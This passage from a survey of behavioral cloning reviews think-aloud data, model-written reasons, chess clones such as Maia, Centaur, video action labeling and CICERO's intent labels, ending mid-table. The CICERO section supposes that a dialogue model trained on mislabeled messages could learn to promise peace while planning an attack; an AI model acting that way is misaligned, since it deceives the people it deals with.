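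The best-known case against trusting the reasons people give is *Telling More Than We Can Know*, by Nisbett and Wilson (1977). In one study, people compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behavior from general beliefs about what causes what, much as an onlooker would. Smith and Miller replied in 1978 that it is more useful to ask when people can report such causes than whether they can. Ericsson and Simon objected that in many of the studies, researchers asked participants about things they had never attended to, or asked too late.

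If Nisbett and Wilson are right about a particular reason, a person's note has no advantage over a model's, since a model that has seen enough human behavior can also guess the reason as an onlooker would. Thinking aloud is more reliable as a record of deliberation. The worker can probably say "I could leave this until Monday" while considering it, even if they would be wrong about what finally decided the matter.

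Such reports can now be collected in bulk. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded 640 people thinking aloud as they played the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle. Software transcribed the recordings and turned them into search graphs, which map the steps each player explored. The final answer alone would contain none of these steps. But the software's coding agreed only moderately with human coding, so a clone trained on these graphs would also learn from the software's misreadings.

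People also leave out parts of their reasoning when they think aloud. In *Unveiling Disparities in Web Task Handling Between Human and Web Agent* (2024), participants did this during fairly simple web tasks, and some explained far more than others. They had particular trouble saying how an action related to what they had done or known before. This is a serious gap in a record of intent, because what someone learned in a phone call that morning is this kind of prior knowledge.

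In *ClearFairy*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to fill such gaps with an AI assistant that asked 12 professional interface designers short questions as they worked. They counted an explanation as strong if it referred to relevant circumstances, drew on prior knowledge or compared alternatives. Designers gave strong explanations for 13.9% of their decisions when simply thinking aloud and 83.2% with the assistant. But the assistant's questions call for explanations, the kind of report that Ericsson and Simon expected to change people's thinking.

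The assistant also learned from each designer's answers and began to propose reasons itself. The designers accepted 85% of these, some after small changes. Some said the proposals helped them recall deeper reasons, though they may equally have adopted a reason that sounded right. Son and colleagues then had a language model predict the designers' next actions. In 66.7% of cases, designers preferred the predictions it made with the captured decisions to those it made without them. This is encouraging, but the captured decisions included actions as well as reasons, and designers may prefer a prediction that doesn't match what they did next.

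*Game-TARS* used thinking aloud to build training data for a game-playing model. It asked players to voice their thoughts at three or more key moments a minute. The minimum rate would give one thought for every two ten-second tasks. A speech recognizer transcribed the audio, and a language model removed noise and made the thoughts more logically consistent. *Game-TARS* then moved each thought to the later action it best matched.

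This pairs each thought with an action, but it may remove useful information from the worker's speech. When a worker says "D12... no, that's the subtotal, D14", the correction shows that they considered D12 and why they rejected it. If the language model shortens this to "The total is in D14", the rejected option is lost, as it is in a record of clicks. Moving each thought next to its action also hides how much earlier the worker had it.

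### Cloning thoughts along with actions

Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, proposed training a model on what demonstrators think as well as what they do. Their model has two parts. At each step, one part writes a thought, and the other chooses an action after reading it. Training minimizes

−Σₜ [α log π(thoughtₜ | m, o₁, …, oₜ, earlier thoughts) + log π(aₜ | m, o₁, …, oₜ, thoughtₜ)]

Here m is the written task, or mission, and α, which Hu and Clune set to 2, is the weight on predicting thoughts. The thought is a note in the training data, but it works like an action when the model runs, because the second part of the model depends on it.

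Hu and Clune had no human thoughts to train on, so they used BabyAI, a grid world of rooms, doors and colored objects that comes with a program for solving its tasks. They translated the program's internal states into sentences such as "open red door to explore" and generated a million demonstrations, adding occasional random thoughts and actions as noise.

The model learned faster than an ordinary clone and ended with a higher success rate. It also beat a version with nearly the same architecture that had no thoughts to imitate, so its size does not explain the result. Its advantage over the ordinary clone grew as tasks became longer or more complex than those in training. When Hu and Clune gave the model the solver's thoughts during a test, it did almost perfectly even on the hardest tasks. It had learned to act on thoughts well, so its remaining weakness was in choosing them.

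An early version of the model saw only correct thoughts in training, and in tests it got stuck switching back and forth between wrong plans. Clones of human thinking could fail in the same way. Hu and Clune solved the problem by gradually replacing the solver's thoughts with the model's own during training, so that it could practice recovering from its mistakes.

These results come from a favorable case for thinking aloud. The solver's thoughts were available at every step, and they were accurate by construction because they described the states that had produced its actions. A worker's remarks are sparse and may not be accurate.

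Hu and Clune hoped to use commentary from online videos next. A caption experiment that Baker and colleagues published a year earlier suggests some of the difficulties. About 17,000 hours of their Minecraft videos had closed captions. They split these videos into 30-second chunks and gave the model the same text for every frame in a chunk, which was everything the player said during it plus the line before and the line after. At 20 frames a second, each text applied to 600 frames. If a player said "that's enough wood" at the end of a chunk, the model would receive that remark throughout the half minute of chopping.

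Baker and colleagues tested the model with sentences such as "I'm going to collect seeds", running 1,000 five-minute episodes for each. The model collected substantially more seeds when told to collect seeds and more oak logs when told to chop wood, and it traveled farther when told to explore. But they could not get it to hunt or gather flowers, and asking for a house made no convincing difference. In a crafting menu, naming the item to make had no significant effect. When told to make a wooden pickaxe, the model often made a stone one if it had the materials.

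Baker and colleagues think the model was following the order in which players usually craft tools. If a model can already predict the next action from the situation, a caption can hardly reduce the loss, so the model learns little about using it. This is a general problem for learning from stated reasons, because most remarks accompany behavior that a model could have predicted without them, while a user needs the model to follow instructions that differ from what people usually do.

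### Asking shoppers why

*OPeRA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) collected reasons from people doing their own shopping. A browser plugin logged the actions of 51 people on Amazon over four weeks. After some types of action, it had an 8% chance of showing a question such as "Why did you use this filter?" The full dataset has 604 reasons for 28,904 actions. Filtering left 207 reasons for 5,856 actions, or about one reason for every 28 actions.

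They then asked four language models to predict each shopper's exact next action from the earlier actions and pages, with and without the earlier reasons. They did not train the models on the dataset. Both columns below show results without the shoppers' personal profiles.

| Model | Correct next actions, with reasons | Without reasons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 22.06% | 21.28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.52% | 15.74% |
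| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.75% | 10.08% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.31% | 8.76% |

GPT-4.1's gain amounts to seven of the 902 actions in the test, and two of the models did slightly worse with the reasons. Wang, Lu and colleagues conclude that removing the reasons reduced performance for most models and measures. GPT-4.1 was better at predicting whether a session would end in a purchase when it had the reasons, with an F1 score of 58.5 against 51.2 without them, but the table shows no consistent benefit for predicting next actions.

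This is weak evidence against the value of people's reasons, because there were only 207 reasons across 527 sessions, so most sessions had none. Each reason also explained a click that had already happened, while the models had to predict a later one. "It was the cheapest" may fully explain why someone opened a product page without showing whether they will read the reviews or go back to the search results.

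### Reasons that a model wrote

Because records of people's reasons are scarce, developers often have a language model write reasons from the log. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of adding such reasons in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a reason for each action in 31,865 Amazon sessions, given the page, the action and examples of real shoppers thinking aloud. They then trained each of several models twice on the same human actions, once with the reasons and once without.

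| Model | Correct next actions: actions only | With written reasons | Purchase prediction (F1): actions only | With written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.67% | 17.26% | 26.92% | 33.86% |
| Mistral-7B | 14.17% | 15.84% | 17.99% | 30.12% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.31% | 15.77% | 4.73% | 33.99% |

When they repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B on the OPeRA data, accuracy on next actions rose from 32.04% to 35.14%.

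The reasons helped although they contained nothing about the shoppers that was not in the log. The smaller models may have learned general information about shopping from Claude's reasons, such as which parts of a page matter to someone comparing prices. This would fit the large gain for Llama, the smallest model in the table. Writing a reason before acting also gives a model extra steps of computation, which could also explain the improvement. Training another clone on reasons shuffled between steps would help separate these explanations, because shuffled reasons are just as long but do not fit the action.

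Lu and colleagues aimed only for reasoning that improves predictions, and do not claim to have recovered what shoppers thought. For reasoning that reproduces human cognition, they recommend training on authentic think-aloud data. *Game-TARS* is blunter about reasons added afterwards, and calls an accurate reconstruction of a player's thoughts "nearly impossible".

In OpenCUA, Wang and colleagues added model-written reasons to recordings of people using desktop computers. A model trained on only the screens and actions from about 27,000 recordings completed 4.4% of the desktop tasks in the OSWorld benchmark. Their full method reached 18.5% with a similar number of recordings. It also changed how the model receives its history and what else it trains on, among other things, so the reasons may account for only part of the difference.

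Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote these reasons after being shown the person's actual action, with a red marker at the position of each click. It also compared the screens before and after each action to find mistakes. The developers excluded the mistaken steps from training, but the reasons for later steps could mention them and how to recover. In a narrower comparison, replacing a shorter style of reasoning with these longer reasons raised the success rate from 11.5% to 15.3%. Both versions had model-written reasons, so this comparison measures the effect of writing better reasons and doesn't show how much having reasons helps.

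The trained model succeeded on 16.9% of tasks when it skipped its reasoning and stated only the next action, compared with 18.5% when it reasoned first. Wang and colleagues warn that results on such benchmarks vary a lot between runs, so the true difference could be smaller or larger. If it is this small, most of the benefit came from training on the reasons rather than from writing them before each action.

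Claude also rewrote the annotators' vague task descriptions to be more precise. This improves the instructions but could blur the difference between what people wanted and what they did. Suppose an annotator describes a task as "update the sheet" and means to put a figure in E14, but clicks D14 by mistake. If the rewritten goal is "replace the total in D14", the record will show the mistake as what the annotator intended.

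A writer who already knows the action can always find a reason for it. *UI-TARS* (2025), which presents another computer-use model, raises the concern that such reasons would match the actions only by coincidence. The paper therefore uses an early version of the model to write a thought and choose an action without seeing what the person did. It repeats this up to a fixed number of times and keeps a thought that led to the person's action.

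This removes the hindsight but introduces a different bias. If the early model gives the person's action a probability of 50%, ten attempts will almost certainly produce a match. If it gives the action a probability of 2%, the chance of a match is only

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

The thoughts that are kept therefore come mainly from steps where the person did what the model would have done. The model could learn the most from steps where people act differently, but those steps rarely get a thought. The method also doesn't solve the problem of the manager's phone call. An early model that has no record of the call will sometimes write "the auditors need both figures" and pick E14. If the worker also chose E14, the thought is kept because the model happened to guess the same action.

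### Skills written from browsing traces

In *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) replace the recorded actions entirely with language. Their system, BrowserBC, turns browsing traces into written skills that an agent reads while it works. They argue that agents can already click and type well enough, and mainly lack knowledge of where to go on a site and when to stop. They think copying raw clicks would not reliably supply this knowledge because page layouts and login states keep changing.

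BrowserBC first removes misclicks, idle waits and repeated attempts from a trace and divides the rest into meaningful parts. A language model then writes a skill card that describes the goal, when the skill applies, the steps, signs of progress and completion, and what to do if something fails. The card leaves out coordinates, page code and personal text. The system merges cards for the same procedure and links related ones. For a new task, it retrieves a few relevant cards and adds them to the agent's context.

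In the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both wrote the cards and carried out the tasks. These experiments compared the same agent with and without cards.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Success without cards | Success with cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena-Hard (self-hosted copies of websites) | 258 | 60.5% | 81.4% |
| ClawBench (live websites) | 152 | 32.9% | 68.4% |

On WebArena-Hard, success on multi-site tasks rose from 43.8% to 75.0%, while success on Reddit tasks, where the agent already did well, rose only from 78.6% to 85.7%. The median number of tool calls fell from 24 to 16. Making the agent follow its cards even when the page contradicted them reduced overall success to 77.5%. In a small test of 30 desktop tasks, the agent solved 11 without cards and 17 with them. The other 13 failed either way because of problems, such as handling file pickers and dialog boxes, that knowing the procedure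 did not solve.

These gains are large, but they do not come from behavioral cloning, because the agent reads the skills and is not trained on them. Jiang and colleagues did not train a clone on the raw actions from the same traces, so their claim that such a clone would be brittle is untested. They also did not give the agent the traces themselves to read, which would have shown whether rewriting them as skills was necessary.

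How much the skills helped depended heavily on which model wrote them. On 30 WebArena-Hard tasks that only required reading information, Jiang and colleagues had two models write skills from identical traces, then gave the skills to a larger and a smaller agent. Skills written by Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the two agents' success rates by 24 and 20 points, while those written by Qwen-3.7-plus barely helped either agent. With Claude's skills, the smaller agent reached 77%, close to the larger agent's 80%.

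Since the traces were the same, the difference must come from the interpreter. Claude may have noticed more in the traces, or it may have added its own knowledge of how websites work. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. If Claude also wrote cards from the task descriptions alone, the difference in success between the two sets of cards would show how much the recorded behavior contributed.

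It is also unclear how much of that behavior was human. Jiang and colleagues present the traces as human in most of their account, but call them "raw agent trajectories" in their conclusion. For ClawBench, they first ran the agent without skills, then wrote skills from the successful runs. The skill writer could also use the task descriptions, the benchmark's scoring rules and verified human demonstrations, where available. They do not report how many skills relied on each source.

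The skills were also closely matched to the tests. On WebArena-Hard, each skill came from demonstrations of the same family of tasks, and on ClawBench, the agent could receive a skill written for the exact case it was attempting. Jiang and colleagues removed answers from the cards, so the agent still had to find them. But the results still mostly measure how well an agent does a task after reading notes on how someone or something did a similar one, and much less how well the skills transfer to unfamiliar work.

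Written skills have one advantage over next-action labels: a model can compare several recordings when writing a skill. If two recordings are identical except that one ends in D14 and the other in E14, the model could notice the conflict and add "Ask whether to keep the old total". Neither worker asked this, so the advice would come from the model's own understanding of office work, prompted by the conflict between the recordings.

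## High-level decisions as actions

A record of high-level decisions shows what a person chose but not how they carried it out. Of the four records of the office worker's ten seconds, only this one has a single entry, "Correct the total". To train a clone on such entries, researchers need to know when each decision arose and what choices the person had at that moment.

In chess, as *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) describes, each board position is a state, the legal moves are the available actions, and the rules determine which position follows each move. The rules also determine when each decision begins, because players take turns and cannot pass.

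### The segmentation problem

In office work, someone has to choose the menu and mark where each decision begins (the segmentation problem). The worker's ten seconds could be one decision (correct the total) or two (act now instead of on Monday, and replace the old figure instead of adding a second one). Choosing D14 over D12 could count as a third. These ways of dividing the work are all defensible, but they would train different clones. If the menu is only "update the sheet", "ask the manager" and "wait", a worker who replaces the total and a worker who puts the new figure beside it get the same label, so a clone cannot learn the difference.

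Annotators also have a hard time telling when a decision began. The worker may have decided when they read the email or only in the last second of the pause. If an annotator pairs the decision with the screen at the moment of the click, the pointer's position already reveals the decision. If the annotator uses a screen from before the worker opened the email, the clone has to choose without the new figure. Annotators also know how the recording ends, so they may label the whole pause "correct the total" even if the worker spent most of it planning to write back.

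A worker who receives an email with a new figure but leaves the spreadsheet until Monday produces no event to label. A dataset built from visible edits will contain only the workers who acted, and a clone trained on it will learn that such an email always leads to an edit. Programs with functions that an agent can call directly provide a ready-made list of actions, but office workers mostly use the screen.

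### How much one move can contain

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, put the average number of legal moves in a chess position at roughly 30. Let D be everything the player thought about before moving, A the move and O the position. Then, on average,

I(D; A | O) ≤ H(A | O) ≤ log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits

This ceiling is the same whether the player thought for a second or an hour. The real figure is lower, because many moves are easy to predict. The clone in *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) had an average perplexity of 4.07, so it was about as uncertain as if four moves were equally likely. Since log₂ 4.07 is about 2.0, a move adds at most about two bits to what the position and the players' ratings already show.

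Deliberation can contain more information than that. Suppose a player seriously considered three other moves and rejected them. There are 3,654 ways to pick three moves from the remaining 29, so if all were equally likely, naming the rejected moves would take 11.8 bits. Real players' candidates are more predictable, but the move played is still not enough to identify them reliably.

The record also leaves out how confident the player was and how they carried out the move. Execution matters less in chess than in office work, because software can make any legal move. But a chess player who accidentally drops a piece on the wrong square still leaves a record of a move they didn't intend.

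### Maia, a clone of chess players

The best-known clones of human chess decisions are the Maia models. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced the first version, a set of nine neural networks. Each learned from 12 million online games between players in a single rating band, with the bands ranging from 1100 to 1900. The networks received the current position and each player's previous six moves, and predicted the next move without searching possible continuations.

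Each network was most accurate at predicting the moves of players rated close to those it had trained on, with peak accuracies between about 51% and 53%. Chess engines, which look for the strongest move, did worse. Stockfish, a leading engine, never matched more than about 41% of people's moves, and its strongest version predicted even fairly weak players better than most of its weakened versions did. Adding search to Maia lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

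Maia-2, by Tang and colleagues, replaced the separate networks with one model that receives both players' ratings. The table shows how often each system's top choice matched the move the person played.

| System | Players rated up to 1600 | 1600–2000 | Over 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, best of three settings | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
| Leela, an engine that learned by playing itself, best of three versions | 40.5% | 44.5% | 48.7% |
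| First Maia, best of three networks | 51.5% | 52.6% | 53.2% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |

Maia-2's predictions also changed more plausibly with players' skill. In 27% of positions, the probability it gave to the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating, compared with 1% for the first Maia.

Chess makes cloning easier because nearly every player is trying to win. Even an engine with no model of human behavior can match about 40% of people's moves by searching for good ones. Office work gives a clone less of this help, because whether D14 or E14 is the right cell depends on what the manager wanted.

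*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version, Maia-3, a transformer that treats each of the board's 64 squares as a separate token. On 884,049 positions from blitz games, Maia-3 predicted 57.1% of moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2, 51.6% for the first Maia and 55.9% for Allie with search.

Maia-3 takes the previous seven positions as input, as well as the current one. In a small version of the model, adding this history raised accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%. Tang and colleagues had left history out of Maia-2 because they reasoned that the current position contains nearly everything relevant to future play and that any effect of history on people's choices was small. Monroe and colleagues point out that people form plans and reveal weaknesses as they play. Earlier moves may therefore contain evidence of intent, but the gain was largest for weaker players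 and could also come from evidence of how well someone is playing that day.

### How much of the rest is random?

For weak and intermediate players, Maia-3's accuracy levels off at around 50%. Monroe and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent play, which a better model could not predict. But a choice can look random because the clone lacks an input that would help explain it.

The clock is one such input. On positions from May 2026, Dziwniel and Lu's clone, which receives the remaining time, predicted 56.8% of moves, compared with 55.5% for Maia-3. Its lead grew to 4.9 percentage points when players had less than 5% of their time left. Replacing its clock data with data from random positions removed 4.3 of those points. The comparison favors their clone because Maia-3's training data excluded moves made under time pressure. On the kind of position Maia-3 was built for, the lead was only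 0.4 points.

Dziwniel and Lu also changed the clock given to the clone while keeping the board the same. In positions where people were very short of time, they blundered on 11.6% of moves. The clone blundered on 11.4% when given the true clock and 9.0% when given one with plenty of time left. It had learned that people make more mistakes in a hurry, which it could not have learned from positions and moves alone.

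Prediction accuracy also depends on who is playing. *Matilda* (2026) describes earlier work in which training Maia further on one person's games raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points, but only with at least 5,000 games from that person. A newer method, Maia4All, can tailor its predictions to a person using about 20 of their games.

None of this recovers the options a player considered. CSSLab's released *Maia-3* software can list several likely moves in a position, but these are moves different players might choose, and one player may have thought of only one of them. Predicting a mistake does not explain it either. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* reports that when someone makes a terrible blunder, such as losing a queen, Maia predicts the exact move more than 25% of the time. But the recorded move is the same whether the player overlooked the capture or misjudged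 a deliberate sacrifice.

### Copying the choice or learning the value of every option

Ruoss and colleagues measured what a model loses when it learns only the chosen move. They took positions from human games, but their demonstrator was Stockfish 16, which spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move. They trained the same kind of network in three ways: to copy Stockfish's best move, to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning from a position, and to predict that estimate for each legal move.

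| What the network learned | Strength, same number of games | Strength, same number of training examples |
|---|---|---|
| The best move (cloning) | 0 | 0 |
| The value of each position | +257 | +264 |
| The value of each move | +492 | +252 |

When the models were trained on the same number of games, the one that predicted the value of each move was strongest, largely because each position then supplies about 30 examples instead of one. With equal numbers of examples, the two value predictors were about equally strong, and the clone was still roughly 250 Elo points weaker than both.

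Ruoss and colleagues think the gap arises mainly because cloning uses only the best move and discards information such as whether the second-best move was nearly as good or lost the game. They suspect that training on the engine's full set of preferences would close most of the gap, but they did not test this.

Computation during play may explain some of the difference. The clone runs its network once to choose a move, while the value predictors run theirs once for every legal move. Monroe and colleagues compared these two methods using a single Leela network trained to predict both moves and results, and evaluating every legal move was 92 points stronger. That network differs from the ones Ruoss and colleagues used, so this is only a rough guide, but the content of the labels probably doesn't explain all 250 points.

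A larger value predictor, not a clone, earned the study's best-known result, a rating of 2895 against people online. The same model's rating against other programs was only 2299.

According to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), a clone of a player who searches also has the usual problem of reaching situations that differ from the recorded ones, because the clone plays without search and is weaker. The same could happen to a clone of people who think before they move.

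It is unclear how far these results carry over to people. Nobody can record a person's estimates for all 30 moves, because people do not evaluate every move. The closest human equivalent is a report of the few options someone considered and why they rejected them.

A model can estimate the value of every move and still lack a plan. When several moves all seemed certain to win, Ruoss and colleagues' model sometimes switched between ways of winning without completing any of them. It had no memory of its earlier moves, so it could not follow through on a plan it had started. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by letting Stockfish choose the move in such positions.

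### Centaur and the choices people make in experiments

Psychology experiments also give participants a fixed menu of actions, because the experimenter decides what they can choose and when. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) used such experiments to train Centaur, a clone of human choices across many tasks. They wrote out 160 experiments as text, with 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people, and trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices by adjusting added parameters equal to 0.15% of the model's size.

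The table shows the average loss per choice, where lower is better. The specialist models are existing psychological models of particular tasks.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without this training | Specialist models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| A familiar task with three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
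| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 1.65 | 1.92 | Not tested |

A loss of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64% for the person's choice, compared with 57% for the specialist models, which Centaur beat in all but one experiment. On logical reasoning, Centaur improved on Llama but may still have done slightly worse than uniform guessing. The questions were based on a law school admission test that gives five options per question. If the experiment kept that format, assigning every option the same probability would score 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

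Binz and colleagues also let Centaur complete experiments on its own, with its earlier choices as input. In one task, some of its simulated participants mainly repeated choices that had been rewarded, others planned ahead using the structure of the task, and others mixed the two, much as people did. These simulations are better evidence about strategy than accuracy on single choices, because the differences show only over a series of decisions.

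Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that Centaur is nevertheless a model of behavior "sans cognition". In their view, a theory of the mind should propose mechanisms and rule some behavior out. No serious theory predicts that people remember long lists better than short ones, for example, but Centaur could learn to predict this if the data contained it. They also point out that people did the original experiments, often with images and time limits, while Centaur received written versions that no participant had seen.

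They also object that the model is vastly larger than its data, since it has 7,000 parameters for every recorded choice and each choice seems to contain at most about five bits. However, most of those parameters come from Llama and stayed fixed. Centaur's training adjusted about ten parameters per choice, which is still a lot but far fewer than 7,000.

The original paper partly answers such criticism. Centaur's accuracy in a set of economic games was 64% for people's choices but only 35% for those of an artificial player with matched statistics, so the trained model does not fit all behavior equally well. This result doesn't answer the objection about mechanisms, because the same method could presumably have produced a good model of the artificial player if that player's choices had been in the training data.

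Binz and colleagues' more substantial answer is to use Centaur as a tool for building theories. In a case study, they had another language model suggest a strategy that would explain people's choices, which they turned into a simple mathematical model. They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the simple model missed, and used those choices to improve the simple model until it predicted as well as Centaur. This is a sensible use of a clone, but the researchers still have to do the explaining. As with intent, better prediction cannot distinguish between two strategies that always lead to the same choices.

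### Diplomacy, where the plan is missing

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their orders at the same time. An online game records every order and message, but not what players were planning when they wrote each message. Meta's Diplomacy team needed those plans to train CICERO, the agent it presented in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* (2022).

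Meta AI describes CICERO as a dialogue model joined to a strategic reasoning engine. The engine predicts what the other players will do and chooses orders, and the dialogue model writes messages to fit those orders. Intents are the orders planned for CICERO and the player it is talking to. The Decoder reports that CICERO recalculates them whenever it sends or receives a message, and submits its latest intent as its orders when the turn ends.

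To learn to write messages that fit a plan, the dialogue model needed human messages labeled with the plans behind them. The player's final orders are the obvious label, but they can be unreliable because players change their minds after sending a message. Suppose France promises England to stay out of the English Channel, and Germany then persuades France to move in. Labeling the promise with the final order would pair a peaceful message with an attack. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to promise peace whenever it planned to attack.

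The team instead used another model to label each message with the orders that the sender and recipient would most likely give if the conversation stopped there. The promise would then probably get the label "stay out of the Channel", which is correct if France meant it.

This method assumes that a plan can be written as a list of orders, which leaves out reasons such as testing whether England can be trusted. It also assumes that messages usually reveal plans. If France was lying from the start, its promise would read like a sincere one and would probably get the same peaceful label. The final order doesn't show whether France lied or later changed its mind, because France enters the Channel in both cases. The later messages from Germany might help, but France could have received them even if it had been lying all along.

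The labels were still useful. In an online question session, the team, posting as MetaAI_Official, said that controlling messages through intents was critical to the project. Without this control, messages were worse and inconsistent with both CICERO's plans and the state of the game. CICERO scored more than double the average of the other players over 40 games in an online league, though much of its strategy came from planning and reinforcement learning rather than cloning.

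An agent could play well even if the labels did not match what the original players intended. A dialogue model can learn to keep its messages consistent with a set of orders even if some of the people it learned from were lying. To check the labels, researchers would have to ask players to write down their planned orders privately before sending each message, then count how often the labels matched.

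## Actions inferred from video

For CICERO, a model supplied the plans that Diplomacy players never wrote down. A model can also supply the actions missing from videos of people using computers. Millions of hours of tutorials and recorded games are online, but few come with a log of the person's keys and mouse movements. An inverse dynamics model (IDM) infers each action from the frames before and after it. The inferred action is called a pseudo-label because it comes from a model instead of a recording device.

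### Labeling 70,000 hours of Minecraft

Baker and colleagues created the training data for VPT, their Minecraft clone, in four steps:

1. They hired people to play Minecraft as usual while software recorded their keys and mouse movements.
2. They trained an IDM to predict each recorded action from a whole clip, including the frames after the action.
3. They collected about 270,000 hours of online video, filtered it down to about 70,000 hours of clean footage, and had the IDM label it.
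4. They trained the clone on these labels in the usual way, letting it see only the past.

The IDM's training loss has the same form as the clone's, but the observations continue to the end of the clip, at frame T:

−Σₜ log p(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, …, o_T)

The best IDM was trained on 1,962 hours of recorded play. On recordings it had not seen, it got 90.6% of key presses right and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movement (R² of 0.97). Each recorded hour made about 36 hours of online video usable. Baker and colleagues estimate that directly recording about as much play as the online video contained would have cost millions of dollars.

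Far fewer hours of recorded play would have been enough for the clones to learn crafting. A further experiment trained IDMs on different amounts of recorded play, used each one to label the same early-game videos, and trained a new clone on each set of labels. The clones crafted nothing unless the IDM had learned from at least 10 hours of play. Crafting rates then rose quickly until about 100 hours and showed little or no gain after that. More recorded play still made the IDM's labels more accurate, which may matter for skills that the experiment did not measure.

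### Why labeling is easier than cloning

An inverse dynamics model (IDM) can use the video frames that follow an action to label it. Suppose a manager tells a worker by phone whether to enter a figure in D14 or E14. A clone without access to the call can't reliably predict which cell the worker will click. The IDM can label the click correctly without information about the call or the worker's reasons, because the figure appears in D14 a moment later.

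Baker and colleagues expected labeling to be easier than cloning because the rules of a game are much simpler than the range of things people do in it. When they trained an inverse dynamics model (IDM) and a clone on the same recordings, the IDM needed about a hundredth as much data to predict actions equally well.

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *D2E*, measured how much future video an IDM needs. They recorded people playing 31 games and trained one IDM on 259 hours from 20 of them. They tested it on six of these games, varying how much future video it received. Given only past and present video, its predictions had a correlation of 0.11 with people's horizontal mouse movements, and its keyboard accuracy was 39%. With 50 milliseconds of future video, the correlation rose to 0.80. With 100 milliseconds, keyboard accuracy reached 73%, and adding more video helped little.

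The version without future frames had the same training objective as a clone, so this is close to a direct comparison of the two tasks. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because each model received its own earlier predictions as input. When a clone predicts a reasonable action that the person didn't take, its later predictions drift away from what the person did, while an IDM can use the next frames to correct its predictions.

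Better labels do not help the clone with the phone call, because it still has to choose a cell before the figure appears.

### Inputs that leave no visible trace

An IDM can only identify an input if its effects differ visibly from those of the alternatives. Bayes' rule shows what happens when they do not. For two possible actions, a and b,

P(a | all frames) / P(b | all frames) = [P(later frames | a, frames so far) / P(later frames | b, frames so far)] × [P(a | frames so far) / P(b | frames so far)]

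The first ratio on the right measures how much better action *a* explains the later frames than the other action does. The second depends only on what an ideal clone could predict from the past. If both actions make the later frames equally likely, the first ratio is 1 and the IDM can do no better than the clone, because it too can only predict the action from the past.

The worker's Cmd+C shows up only in the later paste, so Standard Intelligence gives its IDM minutes of video to connect the two. The exact time of the copy is still uncertain, because the figure was already selected when the recording began and the worker could have pressed Cmd+C at almost any point before clicking on D14. The video would look the same whether the worker copied at once or after eight seconds of thought. If people usually copy just before they move the pointer, the IDM will probably put the copy there, regardless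 of when this worker copied.

Key presses are hard to infer from video when a car is steering against a wall. Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pixels to Keys* that the car's position and direction may stay the same, so the only sign of the press is a slight change in the angle of the wheels. They add that an invisible press can matter later, for instance if it uses up a limited resource or puts an item in the player's inventory. If these presses are missing from the inferred actions, a clone's training data would include the consequences but not the actions that caused them.

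Suppose the worker checks cell D12 by looking at it, without clicking or moving the pointer. The inverse dynamics model (IDM) correctly labels this as a null action, and a recording device would have logged the same thing. The check is missing from the labels because the action space has no entry for looking, so a better IDM would not help. If the worker instead rests the pointer on D12, the video shows it, and an IDM that outputs pointer movements can label the hover.

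Video also may not show settings such as mouse sensitivity. The same camera turn in a game could come from a small hand movement at high sensitivity or a large one at low sensitivity. When Choi and colleagues tested their inverse dynamics model (IDM) on Battlefield 6, a game absent from its training data, the size of its predicted mouse movements was off by a factor of more than three on average. A short sample of recorded play from the game reduced the error to about 7% without further training.

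Guessing actions from what people usually do can also distort what the clone learns. Suppose that when drivers are against a wall, 70% keep steering and 30% let go, and the video looks the same either way. An IDM that always outputs the most likely action will label every driver as steering, so the clone will never learn to let go. If the IDM instead samples from its probabilities, as in Baker and colleagues' formula, the labels keep the right proportions, although many individual labels are wrong.

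### High accuracy and missed keys

Pillai and colleagues at NVIDIA tested how well small IDMs recover individual keys. They trained one on about 25 minutes of the racing game Trackmania and another on about an hour of the first-person game Cyberpunk 2077. Each model took five frames as input, a quarter of a second of video, and predicted which of five keys the player was holding in the middle frame.

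The models were right about 93.8% of key states in Trackmania and 91.1% in Cyberpunk. Accuracy can be high even when a model often misses a rare key, because it also gets credit for every frame in which the key is correctly left up. Suppose a player holds a key in 20 of 1,000 frames, and the model finds 10 of them but also reports the key in 10 frames where it was up. Its accuracy is 98%, but its F1 score is

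2 × 10 / (2 × 10 + 10 + 10) = 0.5

Macro F1 averages the scores for all keys, giving a rare key as much weight as a common one.

| Key | F1 in Trackmania | F1 in Cyberpunk 2077 |
|---|---|---|
| W (forward) | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| A (left) | 0.87 | 0.57 |
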